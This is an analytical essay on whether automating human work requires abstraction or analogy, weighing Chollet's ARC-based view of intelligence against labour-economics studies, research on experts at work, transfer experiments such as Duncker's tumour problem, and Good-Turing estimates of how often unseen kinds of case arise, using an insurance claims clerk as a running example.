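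The difference between the programs starts to matter to the insurer when a new exclusion comes into force. The fast learner then needs to read each new example once and the slow learner ten times, while a programmer has to update the ready-made program. But reading the same 20 claims ten times may take a computer only a few seconds. Slow learning is a serious handicap when the learner needs *new* examples each time, because an insurer could wait years for 200 drone crashes. Chollet leaves computing, time and energy use out of the formula, but lists them as other kinds of efficiency that one might add.

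That omission weakens one piece of evidence in Chollet's favour. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, reports that systems of similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for his framework. But the comparison is based on cost and performance, and a system can spend a great deal on computing while using very little information.

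Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet speaks of computable approximations. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, welcomes the definition but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human ability, and warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Chollet says he never meant to give the one true definition. For automation, the important question is whether systems that score low on his measure would fail at work, and it hardly matters whether he has found the right meaning of "intelligence".

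### Automation without a will of its own

Chollet makes the same distinction in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. Cognitive automation means putting human abstractions into software, either as explicit rules or by fitting a curve to many labelled examples, and using the software for tasks that people normally do. He also describes cognitive assistance, which uses the same technology to help people think. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that sets its own goals and adapts to circumstances its creators never planned for. He compares present AI to a cartoon character, which can perform only the scenes its animators have drawn.

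This contrast ties adaptability to autonomy, but an employer would want to keep them apart. The insurer wants software that can cope with drones but certainly doesn't want it to set its own goals. The 2019 formula doesn't require the two to go together. Chollet chooses not to model why a system pursues its goal, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that his definition applies whether or not a system sets goals for itself. A machine could therefore adapt well enough to replace a great many workers and still have no autonomy in the essay's sense.

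### Patel's question

By June 2024, when Patel interviewed him, Chollet was applying these ideas to language models. He used insects to explain why training can never cover everything. Many insects, he said, live by responses their genes have wired in and hardly need to learn. He argued that if our surroundings had been as predictable as theirs, evolution would have given us a complete program too. Instead we are born knowing little and able to learn fast, so the world must change too much for a fixed program.

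The inference depends on how evolution stores information. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Chollet points out that natural selection stores very little information in genes, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. A change that takes fifty years is too fast for a genome but slow for a company that can retrain its model every few months. The insect argument shows that human lives change faster than genes do, but it doesn't establish whether jobs change faster than models can be retrained.

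He says that a model trained on millions of tasks has seen "zero percent" of the infinite space of tasks. That figure gives equal weight to every possible task, including the vast majority that nobody will ever pay for. By the same measure, a clerk who knows six kinds of claim has seen zero percent of all conceivable claims, but may still be ready for nine in ten of the claims they receive.

Patel asked when a boss would find out that a programmer was secretly a language model fetching templates. Chollet replied that everyone's day is full of novelty, and that Patel himself had never been in that room or interviewed him before. Patel asked again, and Chollet suggested sending the employee an ARC puzzle. When Patel insisted on something that was part of the job, Chollet said that the boss would notice "probably on the first day", and that programmers deal with novelty constantly because the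 real work is building a mental model of the problem.

Chollet never gave the example Patel was asking for. An unfamiliar room is new in a trivial way, since chairs and microphones call for the same behaviour there as anywhere else. He could have described a fault that arises only from how one company's systems interact, which no public text would explain. Patel might have answered that the model can read the company's logs. Chollet also argued that if language models could write software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers any more, but engineers can keep their jobs for years after a machine becomes able to do them.

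Patel described a world in which companies record the screen of every remote worker, train models on the recordings and dismiss the workers, and the models do trillions of dollars' worth of work. He asked whether this would still be memorisation. Chollet said it would, and that it could automate almost anything as long as the distribution was static. Asked whether most jobs were like that, he replied "Potentially," and added that such automation would be valuable but would not be intelligence.

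Both men accept that stored skills are enough for stable work, so they can disagree only about how much work is stable and how far present models go beyond stored skills. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary by a writer who mostly sides with Chollet, describes the unpredictability of the world as Chollet's more fundamental claim. The writer thinks that without this claim, Chollet would be much closer to the people who expect larger models to succeed.

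"Static" needs some care, however. A stored procedure can handle a payroll clerk's tax rates changing every year, because the calculation stays the same. It fails only when the right response changes in a way the procedure doesn't allow for. Chollet gives the example of driverless cars that need fresh training for each city, but it is unclear from this how much of the procedure a new city changes.

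Even then, the speed of retraining matters. Suppose that one new kind of claim appears each month, that each kind makes up 0.1% of claims from then on, and that every retraining adds all the kinds that have appeared. With monthly retraining, the system lacks half a kind on average, so one claim in 2,000 is of a kind it hasn't been trained on. With yearly retraining, it lacks six kinds on average, and the share rises to about one in 170. An insurer that didn't need full automation could pass these claims to a person in either case, but a pilot with a burning engine can't wait for the next retraining.

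### What counts as memorising?

Patel's sharpest objection was to the word "memorisation". We say that a child who learns to solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, but Chollet calls the same achievement memorisation when a model does it. If the word covers whatever models turn out to do, no result could disprove the claim that memorisation can't handle novelty.

Chollet and Patel argued about a problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models were then scoring about 95%. In a class of 30, a fifth of the students are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 11, because the three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students, which add up to 19. Chollet said that a model can recognise the template, insert the numbers and run it. He was willing to call this reasoning, but he reserved a stronger sense of the word for putting together a new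 program on the spot from pieces of old ones.

A system may store answers, procedures, or parts from which it can build procedures. Storing answers is memorisation in the ordinary sense, and it fails as soon as the numbers in a problem change. Storing procedures is what most people mean by learning something. A system that stores and recombines parts is already doing some of what Chollet calls synthesis. He agreed that language models compress what they learn into reusable pieces and generalise to some degree because of it.

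Patel objected that the brain, too, must physically just activate the right circuit. "It's a matter of degree," Chollet answered, saying that people never purely remember or purely reason. A mathematician gets a hunch about the shape of a proof from proofs seen before, then searches for the steps. In Chollet's account, general intelligence needs both memory and the ability to search to some depth.

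That is a reasonable reply, but it fits poorly with his claim in the same interview that language models are "intrinsically limited" to local generalisation because each of them is one big curve. More training might close a difference of degree, but it would not overcome a limit built into the models. He seems to have believed in the limit, because his remedy was to combine networks with program search, the method behind the early ARC winners. Program search can learn from one or two examples but has far too many combinations to try, and a network could suggest where to look.

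Chollet also attached great importance to whether a model changes while it works. One of the best ARC systems of the time, by Jack Cole, had practised on millions of generated puzzles, but it also adjusted its weights separately for every puzzle it was given. Without that step, Chollet said, it would have solved only one or two percent. ARC Prize later described very small networks that do all their substantial puzzle-specific training after the puzzle arrives. "Memorised skill" is a poor description of this approach, because the networks use training to adapt to a new puzzle. Training on examples therefore doesn't have to mean memorising them in advance.

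Compression also led to a disagreement over grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples starts to generalise after much further training. Chollet explained grokking by the principle that the shortest program generalises best, but in 2019 he had warned that the shortest program that fits past data may discard information needed for future cases. Both claims can be true, because compression helps with new cases from the same distribution but can hurt once the distribution changes.

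A difference of degree can still support predictions if someone says beforehand what would count as more than memory, as Chollet did. He told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new relative to its training data. He said that a model scoring 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" mean we were on track for AGI, as long as nobody had trained it on material designed to anticipate the test.

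### What he has said since

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 passed that score in its most expensive setting. In remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet wrote on 20 December 2024 that o3 had an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no earlier GPT-family model had shown, and that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. In January 2025 he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that such a system is no longer "pure memorized skill". He also wrote that a pass indicates rather little about how close the system is to human intelligence.

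This is a real change in his view of what AI systems can do, and it counts against the charge that he would call anything memorisation. His response was still less enthusiastic than "quite possibly, yes" had suggested it would be. He had some reason to hold back, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC training puzzles, and his condition concerned exactly that kind of preparation.

Chollet could accept the result without giving up his theory. He suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that o3 uses a network to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning. This resembles the hybrid he had recommended to Patel. The timing supported the prediction of Patel's friends in the field, who had expected someone to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years. They had thought it would be fairly straightforward, whereas Chollet had called it the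 hard part. In a later talk, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that simply enlarging models has run its course and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt.

His organisation also still holds a version of the older worry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the 2025 contest, finds that the leading models' reasoning is still limited by what their knowledge covers. *ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's page about the benchmark, defines AGI as a system that matches human learning efficiency. A machine could learn less efficiently than humans and still do every existing job, if its makers were willing to pay for the extra practice.

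Chollet's forecast about programmers is harder to judge. He told Patel that in five years there would be more software engineers than in 2024, which can't be checked until June 2029. The number could rise even if machines write most of the code, because cheaper software may lead people to order more of it. His claim that a boss would spot the language model on the first day looks much weaker now. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

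According to Summify's machine-made summary of a more recent podcast, Chollet attributes the success of coding agents to rewards that a computer can verify, such as unit tests. A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right output. An agent writes some code, the tests run, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. No person has to supply the correct answer, so developers can generate huge amounts of practice, as they could with the video games in the 2019 paper.

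If that is the right explanation, training can automate a job even if it is full of novelty, as Chollet always said programming was, because developers can generate practice on new cases before a customer brings one. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisation's December 2025 analysis, gives two matching conditions for automating a kind of task: the model must know enough about the subject, and something must be able to check its attempts. The clerk with the drone claim has no unit test for the meaning of "impact by vehicles", and the check may be a court ruling a year later.

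## How much of human work calls for abstract rules or analogies?

Chollet's claim that everyone's day is full of novelty is at least as much about jobs as about machines, so researchers can study it without running a model. Economists have been sorting people's tasks into types for decades, and other researchers have watched or interviewed technicians, fire officers and biologists at work. Hardly any of them asked whether work contains cases that no training can have covered, but they measured similar things, so their results are easy to mistake for a test of the first premise.

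### What economists mean by "routine"

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why employers who adopted computers also hired more graduates. They treated each job as a bundle of tasks and called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules that a programmer had written down. They also separated manual tasks from those that involve handling information:

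| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning, truck driving |

Their theory predicted that as computing became cheaper, people would do less routine work and more non-routine information work. They tested this by combining official ratings of what each US occupation requires with data on how many people held each occupation between 1960 and 1998. They expressed the results as percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so every average starts at 50. By 1998, analytic non-routine tasks had risen to 58.7 and interactive ones, such as managing and persuading, to 62.2. Routine information work rose slightly in the 1960s but had fallen to 44.4 by 1998. The shifts were largest in the industries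 computerising fastest.

Tasks counted as "non-routine" here because nobody could write down the rules for them, not because they were new. Autor and colleagues give driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples. Most adults do such things thousands of times with small variations, and they need no analogy to do them. A payroll formula, by contrast, is routine even when it is applied to a salary that nobody has ever earned before. So although people seem to concentrate in work whose rules nobody could write down, that doesn't necessarily support the first premise.

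The measurements are even rougher. Autor and colleagues measured analytic non-routine work using a rating of how much mathematics an occupation requires. An engineer who applies the same equations to fifty similar car parks scores high, while a nursery teacher who improvises all day scores low. The rise to 58.7 shows that Americans moved into more mathematical jobs, but not how often anyone faced an unfamiliar problem.

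Autor and colleagues presented the need for explicit rules as a limit of the technology of their time. In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, which were still being developed and had contributed little to the spread of computers. Speech recognition could then handle words and short phrases but only the simplest conversation. Deep networks have since learned to read handwriting, transcribe conversation and, in some cities, drive taxis. Engineers trained these networks on examples without ever discovering the rules for the tasks, so computers are no longer limited to tasks whose rules people can state.

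### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. Programmers can't write instructions for a task that people understand only tacitly, and in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor called this obstacle to automation "Polanyi's paradox".

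Autor described two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough. In some warehouses, for example, robots carry whole shelves across a floor that people have cleared and marked, and a worker at the edge picks out the goods. The other is machine learning, in which a system infers from examples the rule that nobody can state. He was cautious about machine learning, reporting the worry that such systems might be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

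Simplifying the surroundings deserves more attention than it gets in the argument between Chollet and Patel, because it lets employers remove some of the novelty from a job. An insurer could make claimants choose the cause of damage from a menu, and could define "vehicle" in next year's policies to include anything that moves under power. Many unusual claims would then fit a standard category before they reached the clerk. A fire service can do little of this because it doesn't control what burns.

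Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can tell, is also easy to confuse with the need for transfer. People can't explain how they recognise a colleague's face, but the task is familiar because they have done it every morning for years. Tacit knowledge is one reason programmers fail to write rules for such tasks, but it gives no reason to expect a network trained on plenty of examples to fail.

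### When the procedure runs out

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen came closer to the first premise by studying how technicians and control-room operators behave when something goes wrong. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as a clerk's typing, runs smoothly with little conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, the worker recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule, such as "if the repair estimate is missing, write to the claimant". In knowledge-based behaviour, no stored rule fits, so the worker has to state a goal, form a plan and test it, either by trying it out or by thinking it through with a mental model of the system.

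A clerk who has no rule for the drone claim is working at the third level, but Rasmussen's description of that level does not require analogy. An operator can work from a mental model without recalling a similar fault, as the repairer can with a causal model of a boiler. Rasmussen's account therefore fits the view that people need abstraction better than the view that they need analogy.

Workers also avoid the third level when they can. Rasmussen and a colleague had earlier studied technicians who repaired electronic instruments, and found that they rarely worked out how a specific fault would affect a circuit. They preferred quick, general search routines, making many simple checks to locate the fault. These routines required extra measurements but much less thinking, and they worked on instruments the technicians had never opened before. A person can use a general procedure like this on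 a new instrument without forming any new abstractions.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions made under pressure, found something similar among firefighters. In the mid-1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced commanders about difficult incidents. Most commanders said they hadn't compared options, contrary to what the researchers expected. They had recognized the fire as a familiar type, thought of the action that usually works, imagined carrying it out and given the order. By Klein's count, commanders made about four-fifths of 156 decisions this way, even though the interviewers had deliberately asked about unusual incidents.

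Explicit analogies did turn up. One commander saw a billboard on the roof of a burning building and moved the crowd back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard's supports had burned through and it had crashed into the street. This was a useful transfer from one fire to another, but two fires are much more alike than the solar system and the atom.

Klein's result is limited by its reliance on commanders' accounts of their own thinking after the event, since people are not always good at giving such accounts. If the accounts were right, though, the commanders handled most hard cases in a demanding job by recognising types of case they had abstracted from hundreds of fires over twenty-odd years. At a fire, they mostly applied what they had already learned, much as a network with frozen weights applies what it learned in training.

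In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial control, explains why averages of this sort can mislead anyone who plans to automate a job. She points out that designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator with whatever they could not think how to automate. Suppose that an office handles 1,000 claims a week and ten of them are odd, so odd claims make up 1% of its clerks' cases. After a machine takes over the other 990, the remaining job consists entirely of odd claims, even though there are still only ten a week.

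She added that the remaining operators are poorly prepared to cope. They lose skills they no longer practise, and they can't develop a feel for the process by watching a machine run it. Simulators are only a partial remedy, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies instead of specific responses. Her argument about people is close to the case Chollet made against coverage decades later. It doesn't prove the first premise, since designers may leave a task to a person because it is rare, or because it is awkward or expensive to automate. Some of those tasks, such as unjamming a conveyor, need no abstraction.

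### Rating the reasoning in a job

O*NET, the US occupational database that lists inductive reasoning among the claims clerk's abilities, seems to offer a direct measure for the whole economy. Trained analysts read a description of each occupation and rate the importance of 52 abilities to it, from "not important" to "extremely important". They typically rate inductive reasoning about "important", near the middle of the scale. In most jobs, they rate originality, the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas or creative solutions, somewhat lower. Originality ratings are high for designers and research scientists and low for machine operators and cleaners.

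These ratings don't show that half the work in the economy is beyond a system that can't abstract. A second O*NET scale rates the level of each ability, with examples to guide the analysts. For inductive reasoning, the low-level example is deciding what to wear after hearing the weather forecast, and the high-level example is diagnosing a disease from many different laboratory tests. Both involve drawing a conclusion from separate pieces of evidence, and someone can do both for years without meeting a new kind of case. A network trained on past laboratory results might do well at the diagnosis but be no use for choosing clothes.

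The ability ratings also describe workers rather than the tasks they do. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as something a worker uses to perform tasks. Employers may want clerks who reason well because good reasoners learn the job faster, or because one claim in a thousand requires good reasoning, and the rating would be the same either way. The ratings also cover only occupations that already exist.

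Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, used the tasks in O*NET, rather than its ability ratings, to choose tests for comparing AI agents with human workers. The database held 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. They kept the 2,131 tasks, from 287 occupations, that people do on a computer, and labelled the skills involved, concentrating on those that looked feasible to automate. Five broad skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) were used in 71.9% of the work, so a developer could prepare one system for many jobs. But the label "writing" covers both a standard letter and the first insurance clause about drones, and the disagreement over whether automation requires abstraction is about work like the clause.

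Originality needs to be split in the same way. O*NET's low-level example is opening a locked door with a credit card, and its high-level one is inventing a new man-made fibre. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish solving a problem within a given set of concepts from inventing a concept that makes new solutions possible. They argue that a new concept is worth having only when it helps with a whole family of problems. If so, few people need to invent one, because everyone else can use it afterwards. For example, ten thousand clerks may use a category of risk that one actuary invented. Invention could therefore take up a tiny share of people's working hours in an economy that would slowly go wrong without it, and that dependence matters more for full automation than the share of hours does.

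### The general and the tumour

Jobs may not show how often people need to transfer what they know, but experiments can show how often they manage it. The most famous ones use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. Participants have to work out how the doctor can destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

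Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave some people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off, so he sends his army in small groups down different roads to arrive together. A doctor can treat a tumour the same way, by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions so that they add up only where they meet.

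The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. Gick and Holyoak explain how the match is imperfect. The mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them. The story mentions many roads, but the tumour problem mentions no paths into the body, so the solver has to supply them. Dividing an army is simple, but the solver may have to think of using several machines to "divide" a ray.

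Pedone (2001) summarises the results of this experiment and a later series:

| What people received | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|
| The tumour problem alone | About 10% |
| The story first, with no hint | About 30% |
| The story and a hint to use it | About 80% |

The last figure varies between accounts. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives a range of 75% to 92% for people who received the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the original comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

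The hint was only that the story might help, with no explanation of how. Most people could work out the rest for themselves, so their main difficulty was noticing that a story about soldiers had anything to do with medicine. With the hint, the story raised the success rate from 10% to 80%. Without it, the gain was only 20 percentage points instead of 70, so people missed roughly seven-tenths of the benefit of a story they had just read.

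Gick and Holyoak tried to keep the story fresh in people's minds by presenting it without distracting stories, or between two attempts at the tumour problem. People still solved the problem much less often without a hint.

*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) reports more success with transfer. Asking people to summarise a single story, or giving them its principle in words or as a diagram, helped little. When people read two different stories with the same solution and described what they had in common, many formed the general rule that if one strong force would do harm on the way, several weak ones should be sent to converge on the target. People who stated the rule better were more likely to solve the tumour problem. This is direct evidence that abstraction helps people with transfer, and that they seldom abstract much from one example.

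A good description of a problem can make an analogy to an earlier one unnecessary. In a less famous experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked people to solve the fortress problem themselves before they saw the tumour problem. Davies (2003), in a summary of the experiments, reports that 49% came up with the general's plan. That is about five times the unaided rate for the tumour problem, although the two solutions have almost the same structure. The roads probably account for much of the difference, because reading about many roads suggests using several of them.

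### How far is far?

Psychologists have argued about transfer for a century, partly because they mean different things by "far" transfer. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) proposed a way to describe each claim of transfer exactly. They asked what people are supposed to carry over (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for example), how the experimenter measures the improvement, and whether people have to recall the right knowledge unprompted or only apply it. Then they rated the distance between learning and use on six dimensions: subject, physical place, time, purpose (such as schoolwork or play), whether people work alone or with others, and form (such as writing or speech).

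By this scheme, the fortress story is far from the tumour problem in subject but close in almost every other way, since people read both in the same room, on the same day, for the same experimenter. A claim for a car that hit a garden wall and one for a drone that hit a conservatory are close in subject, and the clerk handles both at the same desk for the same purpose. But she may have dealt with the car six years ago. We would therefore learn little about whether she will see the connection by calling the drone claim "far transfer" because it looks exotic.

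The most discouraging results on transfer come from studies of whether training in chess, music or memory tasks makes people better at other things, such as mathematics or reasoning. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled such studies and found that trained groups often did a little better than groups that received no special training. The advantage shrank to almost nothing in better-designed studies, where the comparison group did some other engaging activity. In a 2019 analysis that combined earlier meta-analyses, Sala, Gobet and their colleagues found that memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but far transfer, meaning improvement on dissimilar tasks, was zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

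These studies give little support to the idea that practice at one difficult thing builds a general ability to do others. Sala and Gobet attribute this to the nature of expertise. A chess master has learned an enormous number of chessboard patterns, which are no use in algebra. That agrees well with Klein's fire commanders. But the pooled studies tested whether practice makes people cleverer in general. Someone whom chess has not made cleverer can still solve a new problem by comparing it with an old one, as the clerk with the drone needs to do.

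### Analogies in laboratory meetings

To look for analogies where people had a reason to make them, Kevin Dunbar spent a year in the 1990s with four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, mostly made by people who were trying to form a hypothesis, design an experiment or find out why one had failed.

Only two of the 99 analogies came from outside biology. The scientists typically compared one organism with another, or a failed experiment with a similar one that somebody in the room had once gotten to work. When Dunbar interviewed them later, they had often forgotten the analogies, even those that had helped them reach a conclusion they remembered well. Asking workers or analysts how a job is done may therefore undercount analogies, and most of the evidence from jobs was collected this way.

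Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite several studies outside the sciences in which beginners at statistics, programming and word processing often used one worked example to guide them through another. When people fail to recall a useful case, Petersen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to how the case was stored in memory. A clerk who stored the old claim as "car hits wall" is less likely to recall it for the drone claim than one who stored it as "somebody else's machine damages our customer's property".

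The order of events matters as well. In the classic experiments, people get the helpful story first and the problem afterwards. At work the problem often comes first, as when a technician is stuck on a fault for days and then comes across something relevant. Christensen and Schunn (2005) tested that order by showing people related cues after they had failed to solve insight puzzles. People used the cues without being told of any connection, and they solved more puzzles than they normally did after a break. Having an unsolved problem seems to make people more alert to relevant information.

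Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette also found that people can produce distant analogies freely under some conditions. They collected analogies that politicians and journalists used before the 1995 referendum on Quebec independence, and most came from outside politics, for example from family life or sport. However, these people already had a conclusion and wanted a vivid way to express it, so a politician who compared separation to a divorce may not have learned anything about separation from the comparison.

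### Back at the clerk's desk

One interpretation of these findings is that most work doesn't need far transfer, since far transfer is rare and the work still gets done. Another is that people constantly transfer what they know between similar situations, and laboratory tests miss this because they require far transfer, such as applying a story about soldiers to a problem about tumours.

The first reading is persuasive about individual workers, since a machine can replace a clerk without making analogies that the clerk would miss. It is weaker about work as a whole, because an organisation may depend on analogies that each worker seldom makes. The organisation needs somebody to see each connection only once. Suppose that each clerk has a three-in-ten chance of solving a hard claim, the same as people who tried the tumour problem after reading the story but got no hint. If ten clerks work independently,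 the chance that at least one solves it is about 97%. The real figure is lower, because clerks who trained together will miss the same things. The clerk who solves it tells the others, and the solution becomes a rule.

Dunbar's observations of biologists make the second reading hard to dismiss, and beginners at word processing behave similarly. But this reading gives the necessity claim only limited support, because most everyday transfers are near ones, and Chollet's objections to deep networks are weakest for near transfer. The two analogies that the biologists drew from outside biology are closer to the kind of transfer the necessity claim is about, but nobody knows whether their experiments would have failed without them.

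On the first reading, the clerk will see a strange claim, find no rule for it and pass it on. A machine that did the same would be no worse, as long as it could tell that the claim was strange. On the second reading, she will think of cars, because both cases involve insurance and the policy contains the words "impact by vehicles". That wording works much like Gick and Holyoak's hint, and a machine reading the policy would get it too. Offices contain many such hints, in headings, checklists and remarks from colleagues, so the 80% success rate with a hint may be a better guide to clerical work than the 30% rate without one.

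The readings agree about most of the claims adjuster's week. She settles burst-pipe claims by rule and dishwasher-hose claims by near transfer, and a system trained on a few years of files could handle both. The readings disagree about the claims she refers to her supervisor. The supervisor sees those claims without the routine ones in between, as would any machine that replaced the supervisor.

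## Can training on every task take the place of transfer?

A developer who wanted to replace the supervisor as well could collect examples of the claims she handles, then do the same for the fraud investigators, underwriters and lawyers. If developers could cover nearly every kind of case, it would hardly matter whether handling an uncovered one requires abstraction. Chollet rejects this as a route to general intelligence, which he told Patel "is not task-specific skill scaled up to many skills". But he accepts that stored skills can automate almost any work that stays the same. Whether this approach can automate human work therefore depends on how complete the coverage can get and how long it lasts.

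### One task at a time

In 2020 an AI safety researcher distinguished two approaches to building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design the lamp and the motor separately although both run on electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and can then do others with little or no further training. Most game-playing programs came from the task-based approach. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early product of the generalisation-based approach, only to predict the next word of a text, and it then set records on other language tasks it had not been trained on.

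The boundary between training on a task and transferring to it depends on how one divides up tasks. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, later faced human opponents, who play differently. One can count this as a single task or as transfer between two very similar ones.

The researcher expected the task-based approach to accomplish a lot wherever data are plentiful. It would produce superhuman driverless cars well before the other approach did, and might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company looked much harder, because even writing a speech or choosing whom to hire depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals, the government and how all of these will change. Nobody can simulate that much of the world, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from, since training by trial and reward often took billions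 of steps even on simple tasks. A machine would have to learn planning and other general skills where data are plentiful and apply them to the job. People also transfer skills this way, since neither evolution nor childhood trains anyone to be a chief executive.

This is a prediction about which approach will automate a chief executive's work first. The researcher allowed that an enormous engineering effort, helped by specialised AI systems, might train a machine for the job directly. So the argument suggests that generalising takes less effort, which is a weaker claim than that it is necessary.

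In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) suggests that a large collection of separately developed AI services could automate human tasks step by step, perhaps completely, without any one system that can do everything. He argues that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine narrower ones. An insurer, for example, might use one service to read claims, another to interpret policies and another to look for fraud. Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, so the system that develops a service need not be the one that provides it.

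The collection can take on new kinds of task because it includes a service that develops new services. When drone claims start to arrive, that service has to identify what they have in common, decide which past cases are relevant and build something that can settle them. Drexler therefore moves any abstracting from the machine that handles claims to machines that do the work of the insurer's lawyers and engineers. This brings his view closer to Chollet's, because he equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop capabilities, much as Chollet attributes it to the learner.

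### Estimating what the training missed

An insurer can't count the kinds of claim it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Take a pile of n past claims, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. Call that number N₁. Then:

chance that the next claim is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

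The estimate comes from treating each claim in the pile, in turn, as if it had just arrived. Its kind is new only if no other claim in the pile is of that kind, which is true for N₁ of the n claims. If the next claim comes from the same source as the others, its kind should be new about as often. For example, 600 kinds that appear once in 10,000 claims give an estimate of 6%.

More files reduce that figure, but how fast depends on how the frequencies are spread. The earlier long-tail example gave every odd kind the same frequency, so the unseen share fell off steeply once the training data were large enough. Under a power law, which roughly describes the frequencies of words in a text, there is always another layer of rarer kinds. The kind in place r on the list from most to least common has a frequency proportional to r^(−a), where a is greater than 1. After n claims, the insurer will have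 seen most kinds with a frequency above 1/n, which means those down to about place n^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies of everything further down the list gives:

unseen share ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a)

Here are two invented cases, both of which start at 6%:

| Claims in training | Unseen share if a = 2 | Unseen share if a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
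| 100,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.95% |

In the right-hand column, ten thousand times as many claims reduce the unseen share by a factor of only about six, and most insurers have too few customers to produce that many claims. An employer could see which column its work resembles by computing N₁ / n for a small set of files and then for larger ones.

### Who decides what the kinds are?

The 6% also depends on how the clerk sorts the claims. If she sorts them into fire, water, theft and impact, no kind appears only once, and the estimate is zero. If she sorts by every detail, down to the address and the colour of the carpet, every claim is unique and the estimate is 100%. The insurer wants categories between these extremes, so that claims of the same kind call for the same response. To decide whether the drone belongs with the car, the clerk has to choose which features matter, just as the solver of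 a letter puzzle does with abc and abd. Proposing coverage as an alternative to abstraction therefore already takes some abstraction, because someone has to define what there is to cover.

This objection is sound, but it supports only the weaker reading of "automation requires abstraction", because the finished machine may never need to invent a category itself.

The same difficulty affects testing whether a system can handle new cases. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, want tests in which no problem is too similar to anything in the model's training data. They picture a small ring around each training example that no test problem may enter, but they leave open what "similar" means and how wide the ring should be. A school maths problem with changed numbers would count as new only if the ring were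 narrow.

Good and Turing's estimate assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, as does conventional testing in machine learning. Sculley and colleagues observe that this assumption often fails once a model is in real use, although in older systems the failure usually did only modest harm.

### Rules that go out of date

Suppose that 2% of an insurer's rules change every month and that it retrains its model every six months. None of the model's rules are out of date just after retraining, and about 12% are just before the next one, so the average is about 6%. (The exact figure is a little lower because some rules change twice.)

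That calculation assumes that developers have examples of a new rule as soon as it takes effect. If they need to wait for staff to apply the rule to real claims, the delay adds to the total:

average share out of date ≈ monthly rate of change × (half the months between retrainings + months of delay)

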